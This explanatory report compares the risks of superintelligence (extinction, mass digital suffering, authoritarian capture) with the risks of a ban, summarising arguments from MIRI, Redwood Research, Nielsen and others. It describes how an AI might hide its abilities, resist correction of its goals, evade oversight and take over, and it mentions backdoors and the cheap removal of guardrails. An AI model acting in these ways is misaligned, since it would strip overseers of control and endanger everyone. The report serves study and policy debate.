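# Extinction, mass suffering and authoritarian capture as risks of superintelligence, weighed against the risks of preventing it

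## What are the outcomes, and what are they compared with?

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, from scientific research and programming to persuasion and military planning. No such system exists yet. Several of the largest AI companies want to build one, and a growing number of scientists, politicians and campaigners want governments to stop them. In October 2025 many of these opponents signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which now has 71,390 signatures. The signatories ask for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports building it.

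The case against building superintelligence rests mainly on three possible outcomes: human extinction, suffering on an unprecedented scale, and permanent rule by a few people or one state. Critics of a ban answer that a regime strong enough to enforce it could become tyrannical, fail, or deprive humanity of enormous benefits. The argument has become urgent because some insiders think little time remains. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote in November 2026, "Superintelligence is arriving." Wang was reacting to an announcement the week before by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, who believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, while working with the company's Claude model.

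### Superintelligence, misalignment and takeover

Definitions of superintelligence differ. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who sponsor one of the bills now before lawmakers, include any AI that exceeds human performance across *most* domains and any AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. This is much broader than a definition based on "essentially all" tasks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to outlaw, so a definition this loose could extend a ban meant for future AI to present systems.

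Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It can arise because developers train an AI rather than writing its goals into it line by line. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the system behaves well on the training tasks, and nobody can then edit those weights by hand to install a chosen goal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base much of their argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* on this point. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence.

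*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces the danger to what a system can do, what people permit it to do and how well they can interrupt it. The danger doesn't require a system that hates people. Extra resources and continued operation help with almost any long task, so a system might seek them even if it didn't value them for their own sake. Whether a particular system would do so depends on its design and constraints.

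In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans, whether or not humans survive. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* excludes cases where the AI gains its power by trading with humans and largely keeps its side of the deals. It also excludes cases where a human group controls the AI, because the group then holds the power.

### The three outcomes

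Extinction is the death of every human being. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues describe an uncontrolled superintelligence that covers the planet's surface with datacentres and power plants to get the energy and computing power it needs for its goals. People die because the land, water and air are used for other things. Scher and colleagues note that a superintelligence could also kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI. Predicting extinction is a much stronger claim than predicting disaster, because people live scattered across the globe in very different conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly insist that anyone predicting extinction must explain why intervention, adaptation and simple survival would all fail.

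An s-risk is the risk of suffering far greater than all suffering on Earth so far. In the scenario considered here, a future civilisation uses vast numbers of digital minds, meaning software that has experiences, as labour for its computations. They suffer, and nobody in charge cares or checks. Philosophers dispute whether software could suffer. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* cites factory farming as a precedent for this indifference. The meat industry killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 onwards and about 70 billion in 2020. Its purpose was to produce food, and the suffering was a by-product. The guide, written by people who make s-risks their priority, concedes that the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction.

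Authoritarian capture occurs when a person, small group or state uses advanced AI to gain power that nobody else can check or remove. Suppose one government gets superintelligence first. It uses the AI to speed up its AI research, which widens its lead, and to design weapons that can disable every rival's arsenal at little cost. It then shuts down all other AI programmes. The government could itself be overthrown in what Amadori and colleagues call a "snap coup", in which whoever actually controls the system, perhaps an engineer who has planted a hidden backdoor, turns it against the state that built it.

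Solving the technical problem of alignment would greatly reduce the risk of extinction by a runaway AI, which requires that humans lose control of it. But it might increase the risk of authoritarian capture, which requires that some humans keep control, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence would give a would-be dictator the means to take power.

Lock-in means that a state of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to change. Stable totalitarianism is a global totalitarian regime that lasts an extremely long time.

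### Existential catastrophe

People who study these dangers call the worst of them existential catastrophes, meaning extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Much of that definition depends on what "destroys most of humanity's potential" means. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, examines the meanings it could have.

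Greaves starts with the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species, and revises it to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. The extinction must be premature because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only when the universe runs down. The definition covers more than the human species because it would not in itself be a tragedy if our descendants evolved into a different species with lives as rich as ours.

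An extinction-only definition still leaves out too much. Greaves lists outcomes that look about as bad but that humans survive: a war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, climate damage that greatly and permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, and an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. The last of these is more or less authoritarian capture. The definition would also exclude an s-risk, in which the universe is full of miserable minds rather than empty.

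Some people doubt that extinction would be such a great loss. On a person-affecting view, which counts only benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist anyway, the billions who would never be born are not victims. Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering also make the loss less clear. Greaves observes that people who hold such views may still regard a technologically enabled tyranny as a catastrophe. A definition limited to extinction would leave them without a term for that outcome.

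For those who do think premature extinction enormously bad, Greaves uses it as a yardstick: an existential catastrophe is any event about that bad or worse. In symbols, an event C qualifies if

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

Here V is the value of the future. Its expected value as things stand, E(V), is the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probability. E_C(V) is the expected value if C happens, and E_X(V) is the expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The fraction α sets how close to extinction is close enough. Greaves thinks 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

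To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose the future is worth 100 as things stand and 0 after extinction, and α is 50%, so that any event that lowers the expected value by more than 50 qualifies. In the case Greaves calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a global dictatorship will almost certainly last until humanity ends but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. If life under the regime is worth 5 and an overthrow would restore the full 100, the expected value is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or roughly 6. The takeover has lowered the expected value by about 94, so it qualifies. Measuring humanity's potential by the *best* future still possible would give the absurd result that nothing had been lost, because that future is still worth 100. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, is equivalent to expected value.

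Extinction, valued at 0, is also not the lowest point on the scale. A future in which suffering outweighs everything good could be worth less than 0. Ending up with a future worth −200 instead of one worth 100 would be a loss of 300, compared with a loss of 100 from extinction.

Two of Greaves's harder cases bear directly on tyranny and suffering:

- In "Secret lock-in", an AI-backed dictatorship is permanent but only its inner circle knows. Everyone else goes on hoping. If they later discover the truth, the news is dreadful, and a careless reading of the formula would count the discovery itself as the catastrophe. Greaves's remedy is to ask what an event would *cause*, and to set aside what it would merely reveal. The catastrophe then falls where it should, at the takeover, even though nobody outside the regime could have known.
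- In "Short-lived astronomical suffering", a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, after which life returns to normal. The expected loss of value could match that of extinction, yet the damage is not permanent. A definition that requires permanence, as the one above does, excludes it. Greaves considers the case unrealistic, but it shows that an s-risk and an existential catastrophe are not the same by definition.

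### How the outcomes overlap

More than one of the three outcomes can happen at once, because extinction concerns who is alive, an s-risk concerns how much suffering there is, and capture concerns who holds power. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, sets out four combinations for misaligned AI, which fill the first two rows below. The other two rows add rule by humans.

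| Who holds power, and is there mass suffering? | Humans die out | Humans survive |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI, no mass suffering | The AI wipes out humanity | The AI keeps humans as "pets" and limits their growth |
| Misaligned AI, mass suffering | The AI wipes out humanity, then simulates many suffering alien civilisations | The AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
| A few humans, no mass suffering | Impossible while the rulers live; extinction could come later | A permanent dictatorship with bearable lives |
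| A few humans, mass suffering | Impossible while the rulers live, though digital minds could outlast them | A permanent dictatorship under which most people, or vast numbers of digital minds, live in misery |

The "pets" cell fits none of the three outcomes, because people need not die or suffer terribly and no human is in control. Sienicki and Sienicki call this permanent disempowerment and treat it as a separate outcome that could occur even with material prosperity. It would still be an existential catastrophe if it destroyed most of what humanity could have become.

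Some people could plausibly survive an AI takeover. Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AI took over, humans would go extinct about 25% of the time. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people would die, which brings the expected death toll to roughly half of everyone alive. The notes are described as low-effort and very speculative, so the figures are best read as one informed person's guess. Still, they make it hard to treat "takeover" and "extinction" as synonyms, as much public argument does.

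### Two risky paths

A preventive regime consists of the laws, treaties, monitoring and enforcement used to stop or delay superintelligence. It can be permanent or, as the Future of Life Institute proposes, last only until certain conditions are met. By September 2026, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), legislators in the United States and Britain had bills to stop or delay superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues had already drafted a treaty.

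This report compares the risks of superintelligence with the risks of preventing it, because neither path is safe. Companies are already trying to build superintelligence, and without intervention somebody may succeed. Preventing it would require an apparatus that can find and stop forbidden work anywhere on Earth. The harm such an apparatus might do is a countervailing risk, which is a new risk created by a measure meant to reduce another. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty would forgo beneficial AI and open some routes to authoritarian rule, although they think it would open fewer than the present race does.

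Comparing them requires three terms. *Probability* is how likely an outcome is, from 0 to 1. It can express one person's degree of belief or what the evidence supports, and it always depends on what one takes as given. A 25% chance of extinction *if* AI takes over, for example, differs from a 25% chance of extinction overall. *Severity* is how bad the outcome would be if it happened, which depends on how many lives it affects, how much they suffer, how long it lasts and whether people not yet born count. *Expected loss* is each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its severity, added up over all the outcomes. If a merchant's cargo has a 2% chance of sinking at a cost of £1 million, and a 10% chance of water damage at a cost of £100,000, the expected loss is £20,000 plus £10,000, or £30,000. The merchant can use this figure to compare routes, even though no single voyage will lose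 exactly that amount.

It helps to separate probability from severity, because people who agree about one often disagree about the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, as a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". People may dismiss this risk if they consider only its uncertain likelihood, or want an immediate ban if they consider only its severity.

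### The dispute in brief

Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary, calls for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, some of the scientists feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated the danger, found it extraordinarily small, and went ahead. Browne argues that AI scientists have no such calculation and see no way to control machines smarter than themselves. This is a strong argument about the burden of proof, but the lack of a calculation showing that the risk is low is not evidence that it is high. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, goes further and argues that slowing down would do nothing about the threat, so only a worldwide ban will work.

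Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argued against a ban on superintelligence in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a late 2025 debate with Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. Ball accepts that AI could be dangerous but thinks this is less likely than Tegmark does. He argues that any legal definition would probably cover systems that people want, such as one that solves the open problems of mathematics and speeds up science without threatening anybody. He also argues that finding out whether superintelligence is safe requires building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, he says, only an officially approved group could do that work, which would create a monopoly, perhaps a "global governmental cartel", over the most powerful technology in the world.

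Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence, because it could require companies to show independent experts that their systems are safe enough to sell, as drug makers must. Ball doubted the comparison with drugs and expected such a law to have many side effects and prevent many benefits. Tegmark, Browne, and Scher and colleagues think the dangers of a ban are worth accepting because those of superintelligence are greater. Ball suspects that a ban may do more harm than it prevents.

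## How could superintelligence cause human extinction?

The best-known argument that superintelligence would kill everyone comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who made it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has four steps:

1. AI acquires goals that nobody intended.
2. Power helps the AI achieve those goals.
3. The AI becomes able to overpower humanity.
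4. From then on, humans survive only if the AI's goals give it a reason to keep them alive.

MIRI's *The Problem* makes much the same case and reports that the institute's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Someone who is 90% sure of each of the four steps, given the steps before it, should be only about 66% sure of the conclusion (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To be 90% sure of the conclusion, they would have to be more than 97% sure of each step.

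Optimists also rely on several things going right. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that all of them will, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. William MacAskill, a philosopher less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, answered that a 10% chance is not what their book argues for. He is right, but a 10% chance would still be alarming.

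### Goals nobody intended

MIRI defines an AI's behaviour as goal-oriented if the AI persistently changes the world to bring about a particular long-term outcome. The definition does not mention feelings. The chess program Stockfish behaves this way on a chessboard, where it revises its plan and keeps trying to win whatever its opponent plays. MIRI thinks long, complicated real-world projects require the same persistence, so companies that want AI to complete them will end up with AI that pursues goals.

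An AI's goals may not be the ones its developers intended, because training rewards behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. MIRI compares this to evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food because that once helped. People later invented junk food, which satisfies the taste without helping them pass on their genes. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that slight deviations in a weak AI can likewise become large once it is smarter. Tests may not expose these deviations. MIRI compares testing an AI that has no chance of taking over to judging whether people would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

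*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, says that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could undoubtedly do it, but questions whether anyone should reason about AI as though it had preferences. The chess engine Stockfish offers a partial answer, since you can predict that it will take an undefended queen without deciding whether it "wants" to win. But Stockfish's programmers built it only to win at chess, so it is poor evidence that training will give a general-purpose AI one stable goal that governs everything it does.

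The evolution analogy also has weak points. Evolution shaped humans without foresight and without any test of how they would behave once they had contraceptives. Developers can choose training situations with future misbehaviour in mind, examine the results and train again. MIRI's strongest reply is that nobody can safely test the most important case, in which the AI has a real opportunity to seize power.

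The risk also depends heavily on how a system is trained. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that systems trained to imitate people pose little existential risk, unlike long-term planning agents that are as competent as their developers can make them. This is only partly reassuring, because the leading companies are trying to build systems that plan over the long term.

### Seeking power and getting it

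The second step, which philosophers call instrumental convergence, is that AIs with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. MIRI argues that, besides seeking resources and continued operation, an AI would have reason to stop people from changing its goals. For example, if an AI is trying to move a ball up a hill and people give it a new goal, the ball will probably stay at the bottom. If developers discover a mistake late, the AI might therefore resist the correction.

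*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) weighs two objections to this step and concludes that the argument is credible but not yet established, which would take extensive empirical evidence. The argument works best for open-ended goals, where more resources always mean more of whatever the AI is after. A goal that the AI can finish, or one that rules out certain methods, gives it much less reason to conquer anything. Most people have long-term aims and do not try to take over the world, but they would have no chance of succeeding, so their restraint is weak evidence about how a system that could succeed would behave. Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concludes that extreme confidence is hard to justify in either direction.

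MIRI expects that a superintelligence would beat humanity for the same reason that a 21st-century army would beat an 11th-century one. At a minimum, it imagines a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times faster than normal, getting through about two centuries of thinking a week. MIRI concedes that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, but expects an AI to shorten the delay with simulations, careful planning and very small, fast machinery. Nobody knows by how much, and humans would have longer to notice the physical work if it went slowly.

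In any scenario, MIRI expects the AI to hide its abilities or make itself indispensable until it can strike decisively, rather than fight humans on even terms. It could prepare several plans at once, and only one would have to work.

At the start of 2026, existing AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also points to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. The report's finding covers only existing systems, so it offers little reassurance about superintelligence.

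According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an AI that escaped control would still have to get through several stages to cause human extinction. The AI has to do serious harm in the real world, the harm has to spread, and attempts to stop it have to fail. Then civilisation has to suffer a catastrophe, and efforts to preserve or rebuild what is left have to fail. Evidence for one stage is not evidence for the next, and blocking any essential stage prevents extinction by that path.

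How reassuring these safeguards are depends on how much more capable the AI is than its human opponents. If it is only somewhat more capable, each safeguard is a separate obstacle, and the AI could fail at any of them. If it is vastly more capable, the safeguards may all fail for the same reason, which is that people designed them and the AI can out-think people.

Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions they have not settled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. People tend to neglect the third. Weaker AIs might help researchers with alignment. They might also get caught trying something alarming, which could frighten governments into acting. But MIRI doubts that clear evidence of danger would produce the political will for a halt, particularly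 once the world economy depends on AI.

### Why an indifferent AI might kill people

If the AI wins, it might then kill people for the resources they live on, or to stop them from building a rival AI. MIRI adds that even an AI with nothing to fear from humans might build self-replicating machinery so quickly that its waste and heat would make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

Some people hope that the AI would find humans useful because of comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone worse. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one, and gives the example of horses. After the car arrived, people turned surplus horses into glue instead of continuing to feed them in exchange for work.

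Transformer's *Book Review* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares don't convincingly explain why humans keep monkeys around. This is a good objection to the idea that a more powerful species always exterminates a weaker one with different interests. But monkeys survive partly because some people care about them, and humans have wiped out many other species without meaning to, so it matters whether an AI would care about us, even slightly.

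### Does takeover mean extinction?

In Redwood Research's notes on deaths from AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt thinks there is a good chance that an AI that took over would care at least a little about keeping humans alive, or would have another reason to act as if it did. This is why his estimate of extinction after a takeover is no higher than about 25%.

After a takeover, the AI might expand its industry across the Earth and then into space. To keep humans alive, it would have to pause to move them into shelters or limit the damage its expansion does. Greenblatt guesses that this would delay the expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. An AI that stands to gain the resources of billions of galaxies would lose well under a billionth of them through the delay. Even a tiny motive to spare humans could therefore be enough, although it might not save much else, since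 the AI could boil the oceans while keeping people in shelters.

An AI might keep humans alive because of a preference it picked up in training. It might also do so for trade, if it expects to meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. Greenblatt includes "acausal" trade, a speculative idea in which two parties never communicate and each does what the other would want because it predicts that the other will do the same.

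A tiny motive would not be enough in every case. Greenblatt gives three exceptions:

- The AI is impatient, so that even a month's delay is expensive by its own standards.
- Several AIs are racing to expand and cannot coordinate, and any that stopped to protect humans would lose a substantial share of the resources.
- The AI is mildly in favour of saving humans but never gets around to it, as people and organisations often fail to do cheap things that they don't much care about.

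He puts the chance of at least a small motive at 85%, and the chance that it fails for reasons like these at 20%, so the chance that the motive exists and suffices is roughly 70% (0.85 × 0.8). Allowing for AIs that care a great deal about humans, or that do not want to expand quickly, improves the odds a little. His final estimate is about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

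A tiny motive to spare humans would do little to prevent two other causes of death. The AI might be actively hostile, for example because training left it with strange preferences about humans. Or it might kill people while taking over. A weaker AI could be more lethal in a takeover than a stronger one, because it would have more to fear from the survivors. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs might kill more people.

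| Cause of death, if misaligned AI takes over | Chance of many deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| Active hostility | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No separate figure; it kills about 25% of people on average | 5% |

The extinction figures add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. The estimates for the takeover itself apply only if expansion has not already killed everyone, but allowing for this changes the total by less than a percentage point. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore 25% + (75% × 35%), or about 51%, which he gives as around 50%.

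Since both results assume a takeover, an illustrative 20% chance of takeover would imply a 5% chance of extinction by this route. Greenblatt defines death broadly to include rewiring people's minds without their consent until they are effectively someone else, and scanning people into computers against their will if they would still object after thinking it over. Extinction means that, as a result of the takeover, everyone is dead within 300 years of it.

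### Is a tiny motive enough?

Greenblatt's estimate depends mostly on that 70%, which critics dispute. One reader, in the discussion under Redwood Research's notes, objected that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a slight share of one's resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents will spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Even a billionth of everything within an AI's reach might be a whole galaxy, and an AI that cared only a little about humans might choose the galaxy over them.

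Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, the kind that makes someone willing to give up a billionth of their wealth however rich they turn out to be. He thinks most people would not kill a planet of aliens to get slightly more territory. He's probably right about people, but the two sides disagree about whether AI training produces the same kind of restraint.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence almost certainly won't care about humans in the right way, which they call a narrow target. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of their book's online supplement, they argue that any slight preference for humans would get mixed up with the AI's other preferences. Even conservationists might edit agonising parasites out of nature if they could, and an AI that liked humans might want to edit us too. It might also count every animal as a person and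 build a paradise for nematodes, which far outnumber us.

Soares also replied to Greenblatt. He doubts that trade with aliens is more than 50% likely, and points out that in most versions of that scenario the AI would store people as digital copies, which involves a step most people would call death. He and Greenblatt agree that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and leave any survivors as something like zoo animals, but this doesn't settle whether that outcome would be better than extinction.

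The argument predates Greenblatt's notes. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being “slightly ‘nice’”?* traces it to earlier exchanges in which Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested that AI might be somewhat nice to humans, the way humans are to animals. In a reply to Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%.

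During the discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people from about 25% to 35%, and gave a 25% chance of something "effectively like extinction". He did not make clear whether the extinction estimate covers expansion alone. If it does, it replaces the 15% in the table and brings the total chance of extinction to about 34%.

The death toll of the takeover itself is just as uncertain. Greenblatt notes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that an AI gaining power gradually would do better not to provoke a violent response. Other readers answered that coup leaders need a population to govern and countries to trade with, whereas an AI with enough robots would need neither, and killing people would prevent them from fighting back.

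### Few deaths or nearly everyone?

John-Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, doubts that an AI would kill a moderate share of humanity. He expects either relatively few deaths or almost total extermination. People would fight an AI that was boiling the oceans, and they would either stop it early or be exterminated because they threatened it. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths down while they function, but once they collapse deaths can rise very fast. Levin compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He also thinks that a rogue AI might behave irrationally, in which case we could not predict much by carefully calculating what it would lose by sparing humans.

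Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures cover all outcomes, including those in which the AI behaves well or people keep it under control. They are not conditional on takeover, which makes them easy to misread next to Greenblatt's. Levin's only figure conditional on takeover is for expected deaths, at around 89%.

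Levin does not show how he gets from one to the other, but the numbers fit if takeover occurs in all of the outcomes behind the 29% and the 8%, and in none of the others. Takeover then has a 37% chance. Near-total death follows in 29/37 of those cases, or 78%, and the middle outcomes make up the other 22%. If half of all people die on average in the middle outcomes, expected deaths given takeover are 78% + 11%, or 89% of all people. Greenblatt's 25% should therefore be compared with about 78%, and even that includes cases with a few survivors. On this reading, nearly all of Levin's "few deaths" outcomes are cases in which AI never takes over, and his estimate of deaths after a takeover is much closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's than to Greenblatt's.

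Greenblatt and Levin disagree mainly about how often an AI that has taken over would let most people live. They disagree less about intermediate death tolls than it seems, because Greenblatt's 35% is an average over cases in which anywhere from almost nobody to most of humanity dies. He does not predict that an AI would kill one person in three and then stop. Levin's argument about resistance is a good reason to expect that either almost everyone or almost no one would die, but it is less helpful for judging which. If the AI won before anyone could organise a defence, there would be no fight to escalate, and people's survival would again depend on whether the AI had any motive to spare them.

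### Extinction with obedient AI

All of this assumes that AI escapes human control. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute argues that people focus far too much on that assumption. He worries about the power that superintelligence would bring, whoever wields it. An AI that follows instructions perfectly will also follow those of someone who wants to kill as many people as possible.

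Nielsen's central idea is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity or kill, say, more than 90% of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the view that such technologies exist the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. Nobody knows of one yet. Nielsen's candidates include engineered pandemics and mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules. Some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and several researchers who had been working towards mirror life have publicly given it up. Without superintelligence, humans might take centuries to find a recipe for ruin, or never find one. Superintelligence could find one much sooner, and would also reduce the skill and money needed to use it.

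Some people would try to use superintelligence to cause human extinction. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo recruited more than 10,000 members, including trained scientists, and its leaders set out to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. According to a historian Nielsen cites, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, but its attacks killed dozens. Aum had the intent and some of the expertise, and Nielsen fears that superintelligence would supply the expertise that such groups lack.

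Developers can train AI to refuse such requests, but this protects people only if every developer does it and nobody undoes it. Nielsen expects armies, open-source groups and people who object to restrictions on principle to want models without guardrails. Removing the guardrails is also cheap. One group of researchers spent a few hundred dollars making an open model much more helpful for obtaining pandemic agents. Nielsen also argues that alignment research may increase the danger, because AI that reliably follows instructions is easier to sell, which speeds up development.

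Nielsen says the best reply to his argument is that societies usually deal with new dangers as they arise. Governments can control laboratory equipment, screen orders for dangerous genetic material and watch the few people who want mass death, and superintelligence will help them. He thinks this will work well for a while. It may fail if a dangerous technology is much easier to attack with than to defend against, or if it arrives suddenly. Experts can fail to foresee such a technology, as Admiral William Leahy did when he assured President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off.

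Nobody knows whether a recipe for ruin exists, which leaves a large gap in Nielsen's argument. He admits that both sides are reasoning from toy models and intuition. He also uses "existential risk" loosely, to include disasters that would kill hundreds of millions or billions of people without causing extinction. A weapon that killed 90% of humanity would leave some 800 million survivors. Extinction would require something else to kill them, such as war or the collapse of the systems that supply food and medicine.

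Still, rogue AI is only part of the extinction risk, so finding it implausible is not enough reason to dismiss the whole risk. The danger comes from scientific ability in general and, as Nielsen accepts, is not specific to superintelligence. Weaker AI that is good enough at biology could create some of it.

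## How could superintelligence cause suffering on a vast scale?

A superintelligence could keep people alive and treat them terribly. It could also create new minds that suffer, even if it had killed everyone. Brian Tomasik, who writes about ways to reduce suffering, argued in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) that settling space would probably multiply suffering, whether humans or AI were in control.

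David Althaus and Lukas Gloor took up the argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They credit Tomasik with more or less coining the term "suffering risk" (s-risk), and they complained that people discuss the future as if extinction and utopia were the only possible outcomes. A mostly happy future can still involve an s-risk. If 10^35 happy beings shared the universe with 10^25 miserable ones, only one being in ten billion would be miserable, but there would still be over a million billion miserable beings for every person alive today.

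Max Daniel presented the case at a conference in Boston in 2017, and Tobias Baumann sorted s-risks by cause in 2018. Incidental s-risks are side effects, agential ones are deliberate, and natural ones happen without anyone's involvement, as when animals suffer on a distant planet. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research group, continues this work. Early writing on s-risks focused on side effects, but the center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* is mainly about suffering that an AI creates on purpose.

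### The arithmetic of scale

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. Tomasik notes that life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. Computers that used most of the star's energy could therefore run far more minds than the planet ever held.

This can be compared with past suffering in agony-years, where one agony-year is a year of constant agony for one mind. The comparison deliberately exaggerates past suffering. It assumes that 100 billion people have each lived for 40 years in constant agony, and that 10^19 animals, including insects, have been alive at every moment for 500 million years, in agony as intense as a human's. It also assumes that the digital minds suffer at only 1% of that intensity.

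| | Minds | Years | Intensity | Agony-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All humans so far | 10^11 in total | 40 each | 100% | 4 × 10^12 |
| All animals so far | 10^19 at a time | 500 million | 100% | 5 × 10^27 |
| Digital minds around one star | 10^25 at a time | 100,000 | 1% | 10^28 |

The digital minds would pass the human total in about a thousandth of a second and the animal total in 50,000 years. With a thousand stars, they would pass the animal total in 50 years.

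The total is the same if 99 of every 100 minds are content and the other is in agony. That case would also meet Sotala and Gloor's definition of an s-risk, which counts only severe suffering. People who deny that mild pains can add up to something as bad as torture would accept this version too.

### Could software suffer?

Almost all the large estimates of future suffering depend on digital minds. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters. They asked only about digital minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one. The median chance that one will be created was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

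Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took digital minds seriously. The participants were split over whether the good in digital minds' lives would outweigh the bad, with a slight lean towards good.

Participants who assumed that the first digital mind arrives by 2040 expected digital minds to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years. That is fast, but a billion minds in constant agony would take 4,000 years to match even the exaggerated human total in the table. For an s-risk, the population would have to keep growing far beyond this, probably into space.

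A mind that has experiences might still be unable to suffer. Sotala and Gloor argue that pain evolved because it guides behaviour, and that it may be the simplest way to do so, in which case engineers or AIs might reinvent it. If simple algorithms can suffer, an AI could inadvertently create huge numbers of victims. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has suggested, it would be rarer and easier to avoid. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) ranks AI suffering as the most significant of four risks, mainly because there could be so many AIs. It places most of that risk in cases where AI is conscious, including those where the public wrongly believes it is not.

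### Suffering as a by-product

A superintelligence with almost any large project would need workers, factories and research. It might build digital workers that feel pain, because pain makes them work well. It might also simulate evolution to find out how common alien civilisations are, or simulate human beings to study their psychology. If the simulations were detailed enough, the creatures in them would be conscious. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime".

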